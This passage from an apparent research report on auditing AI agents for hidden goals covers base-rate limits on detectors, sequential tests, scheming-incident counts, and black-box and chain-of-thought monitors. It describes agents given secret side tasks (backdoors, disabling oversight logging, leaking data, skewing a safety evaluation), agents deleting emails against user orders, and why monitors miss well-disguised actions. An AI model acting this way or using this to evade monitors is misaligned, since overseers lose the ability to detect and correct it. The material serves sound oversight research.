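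Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens to the medical example under less generous assumptions.

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound for treatment 1 over 0 | Lower bound for treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and pursues the measured goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its world model may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of measured successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
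| Its goal has no known relation to the measured one | −1 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

The row about an unrelated goal matters most for covert goal pursuit. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal cannot assume that it resembles the official one. Without an assumption of that kind, the auditor cannot use the record to rule out any preference the agent might have in the new situation.

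No amount of external data can settle some questions about an agent's intent. Bellot and colleagues prove that any external behaviour is consistent with an AI system that intends to be fair, in the sense that it would expect the same result for a person if they had belonged to a different group. An auditor could show that a recruitment agent rejects more women than men, but could not show from its decisions alone that it believes a rejected woman would have done better as a man.

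### Goals that wait for a condition

Suppose two bug-fixing agents have each completed 1,000 tasks and left identical logs. The first agent's only goal is to fix bugs. The second would send the customer database to an outside server if the company announced plans to replace the agent, but the company has never done so. The second agent has not had to deceive anyone, because it has had no reason so far to act differently from the first.

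An auditor can't use the logs to tell these agents apart. Each recorded action is equally likely under either goal, so by Bayes' rule the logs don't change the auditor's initial suspicion, and another 1,000 logs without an announcement wouldn't either. In the formula above, P, S1 and S2 are all zero for a condition that never occurred, and the smallest possible gap is −1.

A condition that occurred only a few times gives the auditor some evidence, but less than the length of the log suggests. Suppose that in a log of 1,000 tasks the company announced a replacement three times, and the agent behaved well each time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the agent could still misbehave in up to 63 per cent of such cases. The auditor would need about 300 clean cases to bring that figure down to 1 per cent, and the 997 tasks without an announcement do not count towards the 300.

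Simplicity helps more here than it did against the opposite planner. "Fix bugs" is a shorter description than "fix bugs until the company announces a replacement, then take the database", and there are countless possible conditions, so an auditor has reason to give any particular one a low probability. That is a sensible starting point for goals that arise by accident, but it is much less reassuring if somebody may have deliberately trained a conditional goal into the agent, because that person would have chosen the condition for its usefulness rather than its simplicity.

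The auditor can at least list the conditions that matter and check whether the log contains them. For the bug-fixing agent, these might include finding a password with wide access, receiving an instruction to shut down, or working while the security team's systems are offline. Some conditions can never appear in a log, such as running on a machine that keeps no records. If an agent would misbehave only on such a machine, the log will never include the misbehaviour.

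### What a log can still exclude

An auditor often doesn't need to identify a goal uniquely. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result. If an agent keeps the same tools and the same kinds of task, its past behaviour may be a good guide to its future behaviour, whatever its goal. The constant reward is an exception because it fits any record, so an auditor can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

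With a reasonable assumption about competence, the auditor can also exclude many goals. Suppose a purchasing agent had 1,000 chances to buy from Supplier X at the price other suppliers charged, and never did. An agent that wanted to enrich Supplier X, and knew how, would be very unlikely to miss every chance. In the goal-recognition formula with β = 1, passing up five opportunities worth 2 units each makes the record about 22,000 times less likely if the agent has this goal than if it doesn't. This excludes a standing wish to favour Supplier X, but not a plan to start favouring it after the next audit.

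The auditor can also exclude some goals that require a distinctive step. If complete network records show that no data left the machine, the agent did not send the customer list during that period. A competent agent with a working connection would have sent the list if it wanted to do so as soon as possible.

An auditor may also be able to predict some future actions from past results. If nine in ten tasks already involve a restricted network, and the agent has done much better by asking for access than by trying to get around the restriction, the auditor may be able to predict that it will still ask when the company extends the restriction to every task. This requires data on how both approaches turned out and confidence that the agent is pursuing the success that the auditor measures. An agent that wanted the access for something else might count a successful request as a failure if it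 also led to human review.

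## Why most alarms about rare events are false

An auditor responsible for thousands of agents cannot read every log, so a detector has to select which ones to review. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a year, where a run is one task from start to finish. In 1 run in 10,000, the agent covertly pursues an unauthorised goal. The detector flags 90 per cent of these runs and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

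A detector that flags 90 per cent of covert runs and 1 per cent of innocent ones will raise mostly false alarms when covert runs are rare. If 100 of a million runs are covert, it flags 90 of them and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent runs. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, so the precision is about 0.9 per cent.

The same count works for any detector. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of covert runs that raise an alarm) and f the false-alarm rate. Among N runs there are N × b × d true alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. N cancels out, which leaves:

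```
precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)
```

Reducing false alarms would improve precision far more than catching more covert runs. Catching every covert run would add only 10 true alarms and raise the precision to 1 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only 90 of the 999,900 innocent runs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 per cent. The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 90 per cent of covert runs.

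| False-alarm rate | 1 run in 100 is covert | 1 run in 10,000 is covert | 1 run in 1,000,000 is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 47% | 0.9% |

Precision in a laboratory test can be a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. AlignmentCheck's precision was 95.9 per cent on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded in almost a quarter of the runs. If attacks succeeded in only 1 in 10,000 runs, the same error rates would give a precision below 1 per cent.

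Even so, an alarm raises the probability that a run is covert about 90-fold, and the detector narrows a million logs to about 10,000. Running a second detector with the same error rates on those logs would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 45 per cent. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. If both raise an alarm whenever an agent copies a password file, the second will repeat most of the first one's false alarms.

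### The same problem in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that looks for hackers on a computer network. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of people who have a disease and 99 per cent of people who don't. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging the result by the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the disease is.

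Axelsson then imagines a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries, so only 1 entry in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of these entries would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so only 1 alarm in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would have been real. A few of the best came close to the target. Those detectors are long out of date, and Axelsson assumed the size of the network and the number of intrusions, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the technology.

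The number of false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson had no experiments on intrusion detection, so relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Air traffic controllers showed no such loss of trust in the study by Wickens and colleagues, but they were also watching the traffic themselves.

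The paper also raises what it calls the "unit of analysis problem", which is how much data counts as one case. The choice of unit can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 innocent action in 10,000. If a run contains 200 actions and the errors are independent, the detector will wrongly flag about 2 per cent of innocent runs. An auditor given a very low false-alarm rate should ask whether it is per action, per run or per day.

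Investigating every alarm is expensive, while ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" to avoid both extremes. An auditor of agents could likewise wait before acting on a weak suspicion and see whether the agent's later actions strengthen it.

### Evidence that builds up over a long log

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) shows how long to wait before deciding between two hypotheses, such as "this agent is honest" and "this agent has a particular hidden goal". The test updates the comparison after every action.

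1. Work out how probable the action is under each hypothesis.
2. Divide the probability under the hidden goal by the probability under honesty.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the result and add it to a running total.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, clear the agent if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise wait for the next action.

The upper limit is roughly ln(1/false-alarm rate). The running total is in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the hidden goal by about 2.72, and 0.01 nats multiplies them by about 1.01. The time needed to catch an agent that does have the hidden goal is roughly:

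```
actions needed ≈ ln(1 / false-alarm rate) / average nats per action
```

For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the upper limit is 9.21 nats. If each action contributes 0.01 nats on average, the auditor needs about 920 actions to reach that limit.

Suppose a purchasing agent chooses between two suppliers that charge the same price. An honest agent picks at random, while an agent with a slight hidden preference chooses Supplier X 57 per cent of the time. Each purchase from Supplier X adds 0.131 nats to the total evidence for the preference, and each purchase from the other supplier subtracts 0.151. For the biased agent, the average gain is just under 0.01 nats per purchase, which is very weak evidence. A stronger preference would be detectable after far fewer purchases.

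| Share of purchases from Supplier X | Average nats per purchase | Purchases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 53.5% | 0.0025 | about 3,760 |
| 57% | 0.0098 | about 940 |
| 75% | 0.13 | about 70 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 14 |

Halving a small bias makes it take about four times as long to detect. Making false alarms much rarer takes relatively few extra actions, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of how rare they must be. At 0.01 nats of evidence per action, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes about 460 more actions. If 1 agent in 10,000 has the hidden goal and the test catches nearly all of them, that reduction raises the share of alarms that are real from about half to 99 per cent. An honest agent would usually be cleared sooner than a biased one would be flagged. If the auditor accepts a 10 per cent miss rate, an agent is cleared when its total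 evidence falls to −2.3 nats, which takes an honest agent about 230 actions on average.

These figures depend on the assumed probabilities being right. If honest agents also buy from Supplier X 57 per cent of the time, perhaps because it comes first on the list, the test will flag most of them, whatever false-alarm rate the auditor chose. More data would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

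The auditor also has to know which hidden goal to test for. Testing for 1,000 possible goals creates 1,000 opportunities for a false alarm. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to limit the rate for each test to 1 in 10 million, which takes about 690 more actions if each provides 0.01 nats of evidence. No log, however long, can expose a goal that affects the agent's actions only under a condition that hasn't occurred yet.

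Most individual logs are too short. The seven lines of the login log would provide only 0.07 nats at this rate, so the auditor would have to combine many runs. Combining runs makes sense only if they share the same goal, for example because they all use the same model and instructions.

Counting alarms across many runs can make even a poor detector useful. Suppose 10,000 of the company's runs use a newly updated model, and 100 of them are covert. The detector from the opening example would raise about 189 alarms, compared with about 100 if all the runs were innocent. Chance would rarely change the total by more than 20 or 30, so the auditor could be confident that something had changed, even though more than half of the alarms would be false. The change might be harmless, for example if the updated model had started copying files, but the auditor would know which model to investigate.

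### What drone detectors mistake for drones

Counter-drone teams face the same base-rate problem, because hostile drones are rare compared with the other objects in the sky. In July 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote to airports about its tests of drone detectors. Bloomberg News (2018) reported that the radars had produced many false sightings and had missed drones that hovered in place. Radio traffic around the airports had also drowned out some of the drones' signals.

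Birds are a particular problem for radar because many are about the size of a small drone and fly at similar speeds and heights. A radar sensitive enough to detect the drone will therefore also detect birds. Filtering out objects that barely move reduces clutter from the ground, but it can hide a hovering drone.

The FAA later tested equipment at five airports. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reports that 62 per cent of the detection technologies completed the programme, but the FAA was still analysing their performance at the time. Discussing separate tests, a US transport security official told Defense Daily that small drones "can mimic birds". Radio-signal detectors worked best on drones made by DJI, whose signals are predictable, and had trouble with others. Similarly, in Axelsson's review, intrusion detectors designed to recognise known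 attacks did much worse on attacks their designers had not seen.

In April 2025, the FAA flew more than 100 commercial and home-built drones at Cape May, New Jersey, to test detection equipment. According to Mobility Engineering's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*, the agency reported that the equipment detected and identified all of them. This is a much better result than in 2018, but a detection rate doesn't show how often the equipment gives false alarms. A radar that mistook every bird for a drone could also have detected every drone. To measure the false-alarm rate, the testers would have to count the birds, aircraft and other objects that passed, and how many of them set off an alarm.

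### Thousands of sightings and few confirmed drones

In mid-November 2024, people in New Jersey began reporting mysterious drones at night, and the reports soon spread to other states. Four federal agencies issued a joint statement in December. AAAE (2024), an association of airport executives, recorded that the FBI had received tips about more than 5,000 sightings, which had produced about 100 leads. Murray (2024) reported for ABC News that the agencies found nothing "anomalous" and no threat to national security or public safety.

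The agencies concluded that people had mostly seen lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. They did not say how many of the 5,000 sightings were drones, and the 100 leads are not a count of confirmed drones. In one case, a medical helicopter could not collect a car-crash victim because observers mistook three aircraft heading to a nearby airport for drones. The planes appeared to hover because they were flying towards the observers.

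Some unauthorised drones were flying, and military officials later confirmed hundreds of incursions over US bases during 2024. But a drone report from a member of the public was, by itself, little reason to expect a hostile drone.

A similar wave of reports followed in Europe in the autumn of 2025, including at several airports. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 incidents in 11 countries between August and November, at airports and elsewhere. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) gives the results:

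| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova | 4 |
| Hobby or tourist drones | 3 |
| Other objects, such as aircraft and stars | 11 |
| No evidence to settle the matter | 40 |

Seven of the roughly 60 incidents, or about 12 per cent, definitely involved drones. If all 40 unresolved incidents did too, the figure would be nearly 80 per cent. The precision of these reports is therefore very uncertain. Germany's air navigation service recorded 192 drone-related disturbances at airports in 2025, up from 141 the year before, according to Euronews (2025), but the rise could reflect more drones, more people looking for them, or both.

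The most disruptive unresolved case was the closure of Copenhagen Airport on 22 September 2025. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, report that after nine months of investigation the police could neither confirm nor rule out the presence of drones. The Danish armed forces concluded separately that drones had flown over military sites that September.

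sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026), which draws on the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet, describes what the police had told witnesses in private. The first witness, an airport employee, had never seen a drone in real life. Investigators examined a colleague's video and told her that the large light was a training plane and the small, fast one was a reflection in the camera lens. This is a firmer conclusion than the one the police later gave in public.

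After the first report, the authorities sent up a helicopter to look for the drones, and another employee reported the helicopter as a drone. Anyone counting reports would have seen this as confirmation, but the first alarm had caused the second. An audit of an AI agent could go wrong in the same way. If the auditor sends a second agent to examine a suspicious password file, the new log entries might look like further attempts to steal it.

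### A balloon and a friendly drone in Texas

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas. It had not coordinated with the FAA, which closed the airspace over nearby El Paso on the night of 10 February. The closure was supposed to last ten days, but the FAA lifted it within hours. The government blamed a drone from a Mexican drug cartel.

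An unnamed US official told NPR (2026) that the agency had shot down what now appeared to be a party balloon. One source for ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also said the object was a balloon. Later accounts differ on whether the laser hit anything. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the first firing "did not hit a target".

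Two weeks after the closure, the military used a laser to shoot down a real drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection. The agency was reportedly flying it near troops without telling them. In a joint statement, the government bodies involved called the drone "seemingly threatening".

If the accounts of the balloon are right, the first incident was a detection error, since there was no drone. The second was an error about intent, because there was a drone but the soldiers mistook it for a threat. Better radar might have prevented the first mistake. To avoid the second, the soldiers needed to know who was flying the drone, much as conflict-alert software needs information about what the aircraft will do next to avoid needless alerts.

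Both kinds of error reduce the share of alarms that indicate a real threat:

```
share of alarms that are hostile drones
    = share of alarms that are drones × share of those drones that are hostile
```

If drones cause half of a site's alarms and 1 in 100 of those drones is hostile, only 1 alarm in 200 is a real threat. With perfect detection, every alarm would be a drone, but still only 1 in 100 would be a threat. According to the joint statement on the New Jersey sightings, the United States has more than a million registered drones, and thousands fly lawfully on any given day, so most drones correctly detected near a town will be harmless. The mix of harmless and hostile drones is different at the Mexican border, where cartels routinely use drones to carry drugs and watch patrols. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones there in the last six months of 2024.

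The military has since reported more success there, with officials saying that the laser brought down 11 drones in under two weeks (CBS News, 2026). That suggests the operators can now find and hit drones. Judging how well they recognise threats would also require knowing who owned those drones.

If the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it, an auditor of AI agents should have fewer problems with detection than a radar operator, who has to work out whether a faint echo is a drone. The log records that an agent copied credentials.env. Most of the auditor's false alarms are therefore likely to be errors about the agent's intent, which more precise logging would not remove.

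### The missing base rate for agents

To calculate the precision of an alarm about an AI agent, an auditor needs to know how common covert goal pursuit is, and nobody knows that rate. The Loss of Control Observatory's 698 incidents among more than 183,000 transcripts do not establish it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains where these numbers came from.

The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a conversation, and contained either words related to scheming or expressions of shock or fear. A language model instructed to keep doubtful cases removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model then scored the remaining posts out of 9, and the researchers counted those that scored at least 5.

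| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The 183,420 transcripts came from posts that already looked suspicious, so they don't represent how people use AI, or even the conversations people share. The 698 incidents are 0.4 per cent of those transcripts and 0.02 per cent of all the posts collected, but neither percentage is a base rate, because the search selected for alarming posts.

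A bigger problem is that users chose what to post. Suppose agents misbehave in 1 run in 10,000, and users notice half of these cases and post a tenth of those they notice. Suppose they also post 1 in 100,000 ordinary runs. A million runs would then produce 5 posts about misbehaviour and 10 about ordinary work. A third of the posts would show misbehaviour, although the true rate is 0.01 per cent. If users became twice as likely to post the misbehaviour they notice, the share would rise to half even if the agents behaved the same.

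These figures could also be too low, because nobody posts about an agent that hides its goal successfully. The behaviour that most concerns an auditor is therefore the least likely to appear in them. The true rate of covert goal pursuit could be higher or lower than the figures suggest.

The incidents also include more than covert goal pursuit. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only disobedience or only concealment. In one case, an agent deleted hundreds of emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, rated 8 out of 9, an agent published a blog post openly attacking a software project volunteer who had rejected its code. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility.

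The trend may be more informative than the total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7, so general interest in the subject does not explain the whole increase. The researchers suggest that agents may have become more prone to such behaviour or that more people were using them, but accept that users may also have become better at reporting it with good evidence. Testing any of these explanations requires knowing how many runs there were.

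Later figures are no easier to interpret. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, puts the Observatory's count for July 2026 at more than 300, nearly double the figure for June. If the counting method did not change, June's count was about half that of the month to 12 March. It seems unlikely that agent use also halved, so the monthly count probably depends on more than the amount of use.

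*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Such behaviour may be very rare, but it would also be unlikely to enter the catalogue, because an agent that erased the evidence would leave little to document.

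To avoid relying on what people choose to report, an operator or model supplier could pick runs at random and have experts examine them thoroughly. If the experts found no covert runs among 30,000, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 10,000. At half an hour per log, the review would take 15,000 hours, and it would cover only the kinds of covert behaviour the experts could recognise.

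## How well AI monitors detect hidden goals from actions alone

An expert who needs half an hour per log cannot read a million logs, so many operators have a language model read them first. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common for one model to review another's actions, its chain of thought, or both. An outside auditor has only the actions, so needs an action-only monitor, which works in four steps.

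1. Software collects a transcript of the run, with the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. It removes any reasoning text.
2. A language model receives the transcript and an instruction to look for signs of a hidden goal.
3. The model writes a short assessment and gives a suspicion score, for example from 1 to 10.
4. Software sends every case that reaches a chosen score to a person.

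Suppose a monitor gives the login log a 6 because the agent copied credentials.env. Nobody would look at the log if the threshold were 8. Lowering the threshold to 5 would get it reviewed, but the reviewer would also have to read every other log that scored 5 or more.

### Transcripts with a known secret

To measure how well such monitors work, researchers need transcripts in which they know whether the agent had a hidden goal. Real examples are scarce, so Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues made their own for *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). Their definition of scheming, which requires both a misaligned aim and deliberate deception about it, is close to covert goal pursuit.

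The researchers used language models to write 2,000 artificial transcripts for developing the monitors, half with scheming and half without. They produced 1,000 of them with a method called STRIDE, in which one model writes the whole transcript, including the computer's replies, and revises it until a second model rates its realism at least 7 out of 10. They produced the other 1,000 with a method called Gloom, in which one model plays the agent and another plays the computer. Gloom can also produce honest agents that make clumsy mistakes, so that a monitor has to distinguish accidents from scheming.

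Another model then checked that each scheming agent had done what it was supposed to do. The researchers told this checker the secret aim. Without that information, it would probably have missed the same well-hidden cases as the monitors and discarded them, leaving a set of transcripts that was too easy.

The test used 7,500 other transcripts from agents that ran real code in isolated computer environments. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each drove a third of the agents. In half of the transcripts, the agent had received a secret side task after its main one, and the researchers deleted that instruction before giving the transcript to the monitor. The transcripts came from five settings, with 1,500 from each.

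| Setting | Example of an assigned task | Example of a secret task |
|---|---|---|
| BashBench | Extract error logs | Download and run a malicious script |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | Add storage to a cloud system | Add a backdoor with administrator rights |
| RogueEval | Change the code that runs a language model | Turn off the logging used for oversight |
| AgentDojo | Transfer money | Leak account details |
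| SHADE Arena | Schedule a meeting by email | Forward private emails to an outsider |

After each run, software checked whether the agent had completed the secret task, so the labels did not depend on anyone's judgement. The 3,750 runs without a secret task also give much better evidence about false alarms on ordinary work than the 97 attack-free runs in Copty and colleagues' test.

### What a score of 0.866 means

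A ROC curve shows the share of guilty cases that a monitor catches at each false-alarm rate. The area under the whole curve, which Oliva and colleagues used for ships in the Baltic, gives credit for performance at thresholds where a monitor flags most of the innocent cases. No team of reviewers could work with such a threshold. Storf and colleagues therefore counted only false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.20:

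```
partial AUROC = area under the curve from 0 to 0.20, divided by 0.20
```

The score is the monitor's average detection rate as its false positive rate rises from 0 to 0.20. A perfect monitor scores 1.0. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.1, because it flags guilty and innocent cases equally often and its detection rate therefore also rises from 0 to 0.20.

The researchers wrote or generated 15 different instructions, tried each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and took the combination that did best on each set of artificial transcripts. On the 7,500 test transcripts, the one chosen with Gloom scored 0.853 and the one chosen with STRIDE scored 0.866. So a monitor selected entirely on artificial transcripts caught, on average, about 87 per cent of the completed secret tasks in more realistic ones.

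That average is a poor guide to detection at the low false-alarm rates an auditor needs when hidden goals are rare, because rates between 0 and 1 per cent make up only a twentieth of the range. A monitor could score 0.866 by catching nothing at false-alarm rates below 2.7 per cent and everything above that. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the score is consistent with any detection rate from 0 to 91 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but an auditor would need to know the detection rate at the intended threshold. At the top of the range, a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would send reviewers about 200,000 innocent runs out of every million.

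The monitor's performance also depended heavily on the form of its answer. In one comparison on the artificial transcripts, a monitor that answered only yes or no had a partial AUROC of 0.27. Averaging five such answers raised it to 0.50 but took five times as much compute, while a single score from 1 to 10 raised it to 0.91. A single yes or no doesn't rank the flagged cases, so the auditor cannot choose to review only the most suspicious ones.

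### Why further tuning brought little improvement

Storf and colleagues then tried to improve the instructions further. People studied the monitor's mistakes, added wording to correct them, and tested several versions in each of up to three rounds. Optimisation software also rewrote the instructions automatically. Most of these revisions either made no significant difference on the test transcripts or made the results worse, because the instructions had become fitted to quirks of the artificial examples. In one case, using the STRIDE transcripts, people significantly improved on the best of the 15 instructions, so 0.866 isn't a firm upper limit.

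A smaller experiment with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, followed the same pattern. Its partial AUROC was 0.19 higher with the best of the 15 instructions than with a basic one. Neither rewriting the instruction nor retraining the model on the 2,000 artificial transcripts improved it significantly further.

Differences between the artificial transcripts and the test transcripts are unlikely to explain the whole plateau. The researchers tuned a monitor on 1,000 transcripts that came from the test environments but weren't used in the final test. It scored 0.81, no better than the monitors tuned on artificial transcripts. This doesn't settle the question, because the researchers put only limited effort into tuning it.

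Storf and colleagues suggest that the limit may lie in black-box monitoring itself. This would fit the proofs that different goals can produce identical behaviour, since no instruction can help a monitor distinguish identical logs. But nobody has measured how many of the missed cases were indistinguishable in this way, and some may have contained good evidence that the monitors overlooked.

### Clues that worked and explanations that misled

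The researchers also read the assessments that the better monitors wrote. When these monitors caught an agent, they often relied on one of these clues:

- code that was more complicated than the task required, such as helper functions with no clear use
- a difference between what the agent told the user and what its tool calls did
- code that treated one particular case differently for no obvious reason, which could be a backdoor
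- comments or names that gave the plan away, such as a note about making something "subtle".

A mismatch between what an agent says and what it does seems the most useful sign for an auditor of goals, because it is evidence of concealment as well as of an odd action. In the export-button log, for example, the agent said it had "tidied up" when it had deleted the access log. A revealing comment is even stronger evidence, but only careless agents will leave one.

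Monitors tended to miss suspicious actions that the agent openly reported but described as harmless, explained with a plausible technical reason, or presented as extra help. The agent that repairs the payments page without being asked resembles this last case.

In one STRIDE transcript, a user asks an agent to test two AI models on 1,250 safety questions. The agent finds 58 duplicates with different difficulty ratings and removes them, each time keeping the version marked as easier. This makes the models look safer than they are, which is the agent's secret aim. The agent tells the user about the change and calls it an improvement in data quality. An honest agent might have removed the duplicates by the same rule and given the same explanation.

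Storf and colleagues did not count how often each clue or excuse occurred, so an auditor can use the lists to decide what to check but not to judge how strong each piece of evidence is.

### What the test leaves out

Researchers had assigned the agents their secret tasks. An agent given a second assignment may carry it out in a separate burst of actions, which would be easier to notice than a goal learned in training that affects all of its work. The secret tasks were also clearly harmful, and each agent completed its task within one run. Detecting a purchasing agent that slightly favours one supplier across hundreds of purchases is a very different problem.

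Storf and colleagues excluded about 49 per cent of the runs with a secret task from the test because the agent had not completed the task. This was reasonable, since they couldn't tell whether such an agent had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction, and so couldn't label the run with confidence. In practice, an auditor would want to catch failed attempts, ideally before the agent succeeds. Excluding them could have raised or lowered the score, because some may be clumsy and obvious while others may stop before leaving any trace.

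The agent had a hidden goal in half of the test cases. The partial AUROC depends only on the detection and false-alarm rates, so this proportion does not bias it. But the share of alarms that are correct would be far lower in ordinary use, where hidden goals are rarer.

The score also gives a monitor full credit for rating a guilty agent as suspicious for the wrong reason. For example, a monitor might give a high rating to an agent that was leaking account details because it misidentified the leak as stealing money. The alarm would be useful, but the auditor still wouldn't know the agent's goal.

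### How much the reasoning adds

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI made an early case for reading a model's chain of thought as well as its actions. They asked GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more capable model on programming tasks, and found that reading that model's reasoning could be far more effective than reading its actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), which also favoured chain-of-thought monitoring.

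Storf and colleagues made the same comparison on their test transcripts. Reading an agent's reasoning helped when the agent mentioned its secret task there but its tool calls contained no evidence of it. An outside auditor would have little chance of catching these cases.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives more detailed figures and examines whether looping makes models harder to monitor. A looped model runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it produces each word, so it can do more thinking without writing anything down. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

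Wang and colleagues gave models questions that included a hint, then asked a monitor whether the response showed that the model had relied on it. Since a model might have answered correctly anyway, they first estimated how many of its correct answers were due to the hint:

```
share due to hint = (success with hint − success without hint) / success with hint

monitorability score = share of successes flagged / share due to hint   (at most 1)
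```

Suppose a model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time with the hint and 40 per cent without it. Then at least half of its successes with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 30 per cent of those successes, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent.

The table shows average scores for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the larger of the two main models, run with its normal number of loops and no instruction to hide anything.

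| Type of hint | Monitor reads only the final answer | Monitor reads only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Information the model should take into account (3 tasks) | 86% | 99% |
| The user's guess at the answer (5 tasks) | 6% | 56% |
| All eight tasks | 36% | 72% |

A model usually mentions evidence in its answer if the question supplies that evidence and asks the model to consider it. But when a user happens to guess the right answer, the model may rely on the guess and present only a solution, with almost no sign of what influenced it. A hidden goal is more like the user's guess, because an agent has no ordinary reason to mention it in its output.

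The smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, became much harder to monitor from its answers when the researchers doubled the number of loops. Its average score from answers fell from 33 to 17 per cent, while its score from reasoning fell only from 71 to 69 per cent. In some examples, its answer shrank from more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 6, though its reasoning still discussed the hint. The model may have been explaining less without concealing anything, but a monitor that reads only outputs loses evidence either way. The larger model's score did not fall.

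Looping does not explain the overall gap between answers and reasoning. For seven other models, six of them without loops, the average score was 29 to 64 per cent from answers and 66 to 81 per cent from reasoning. When the researchers told these models to conceal the hint's influence, the scores were 20 to 28 per cent from answers and 66 to 79 per cent from reasoning.

These models were small, and their "actions" were answers to questions. A log of tool calls contains much more information, so the scores don't estimate how well an auditor would do with such a log. They do show that an output may reveal little about why the model produced it.

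### Reasoning is becoming less informative

The advantage of reading the reasoning may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group of AI researchers, recommended the method but warned that it was imperfect and could be fragile. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that better initial training on text improves a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, and that later reinforcement learning can increase its ability to control its written reasoning on request. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

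The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI measured how well models solve maths problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

This trend could narrow the gap between insiders who read an agent's reasoning and outsiders who read only its actions, but only by making the insiders' evidence worse.

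### Action-only monitoring as a floor

Jordan Taylor of AISI, summarising its *Loss of Oversight* report, describes action-only monitoring as a floor for oversight, but not sufficient on its own. It provides basic protection against obviously incriminating actions, such as sending the customer database to a stranger, but much less against a subtle weakness in session.py.

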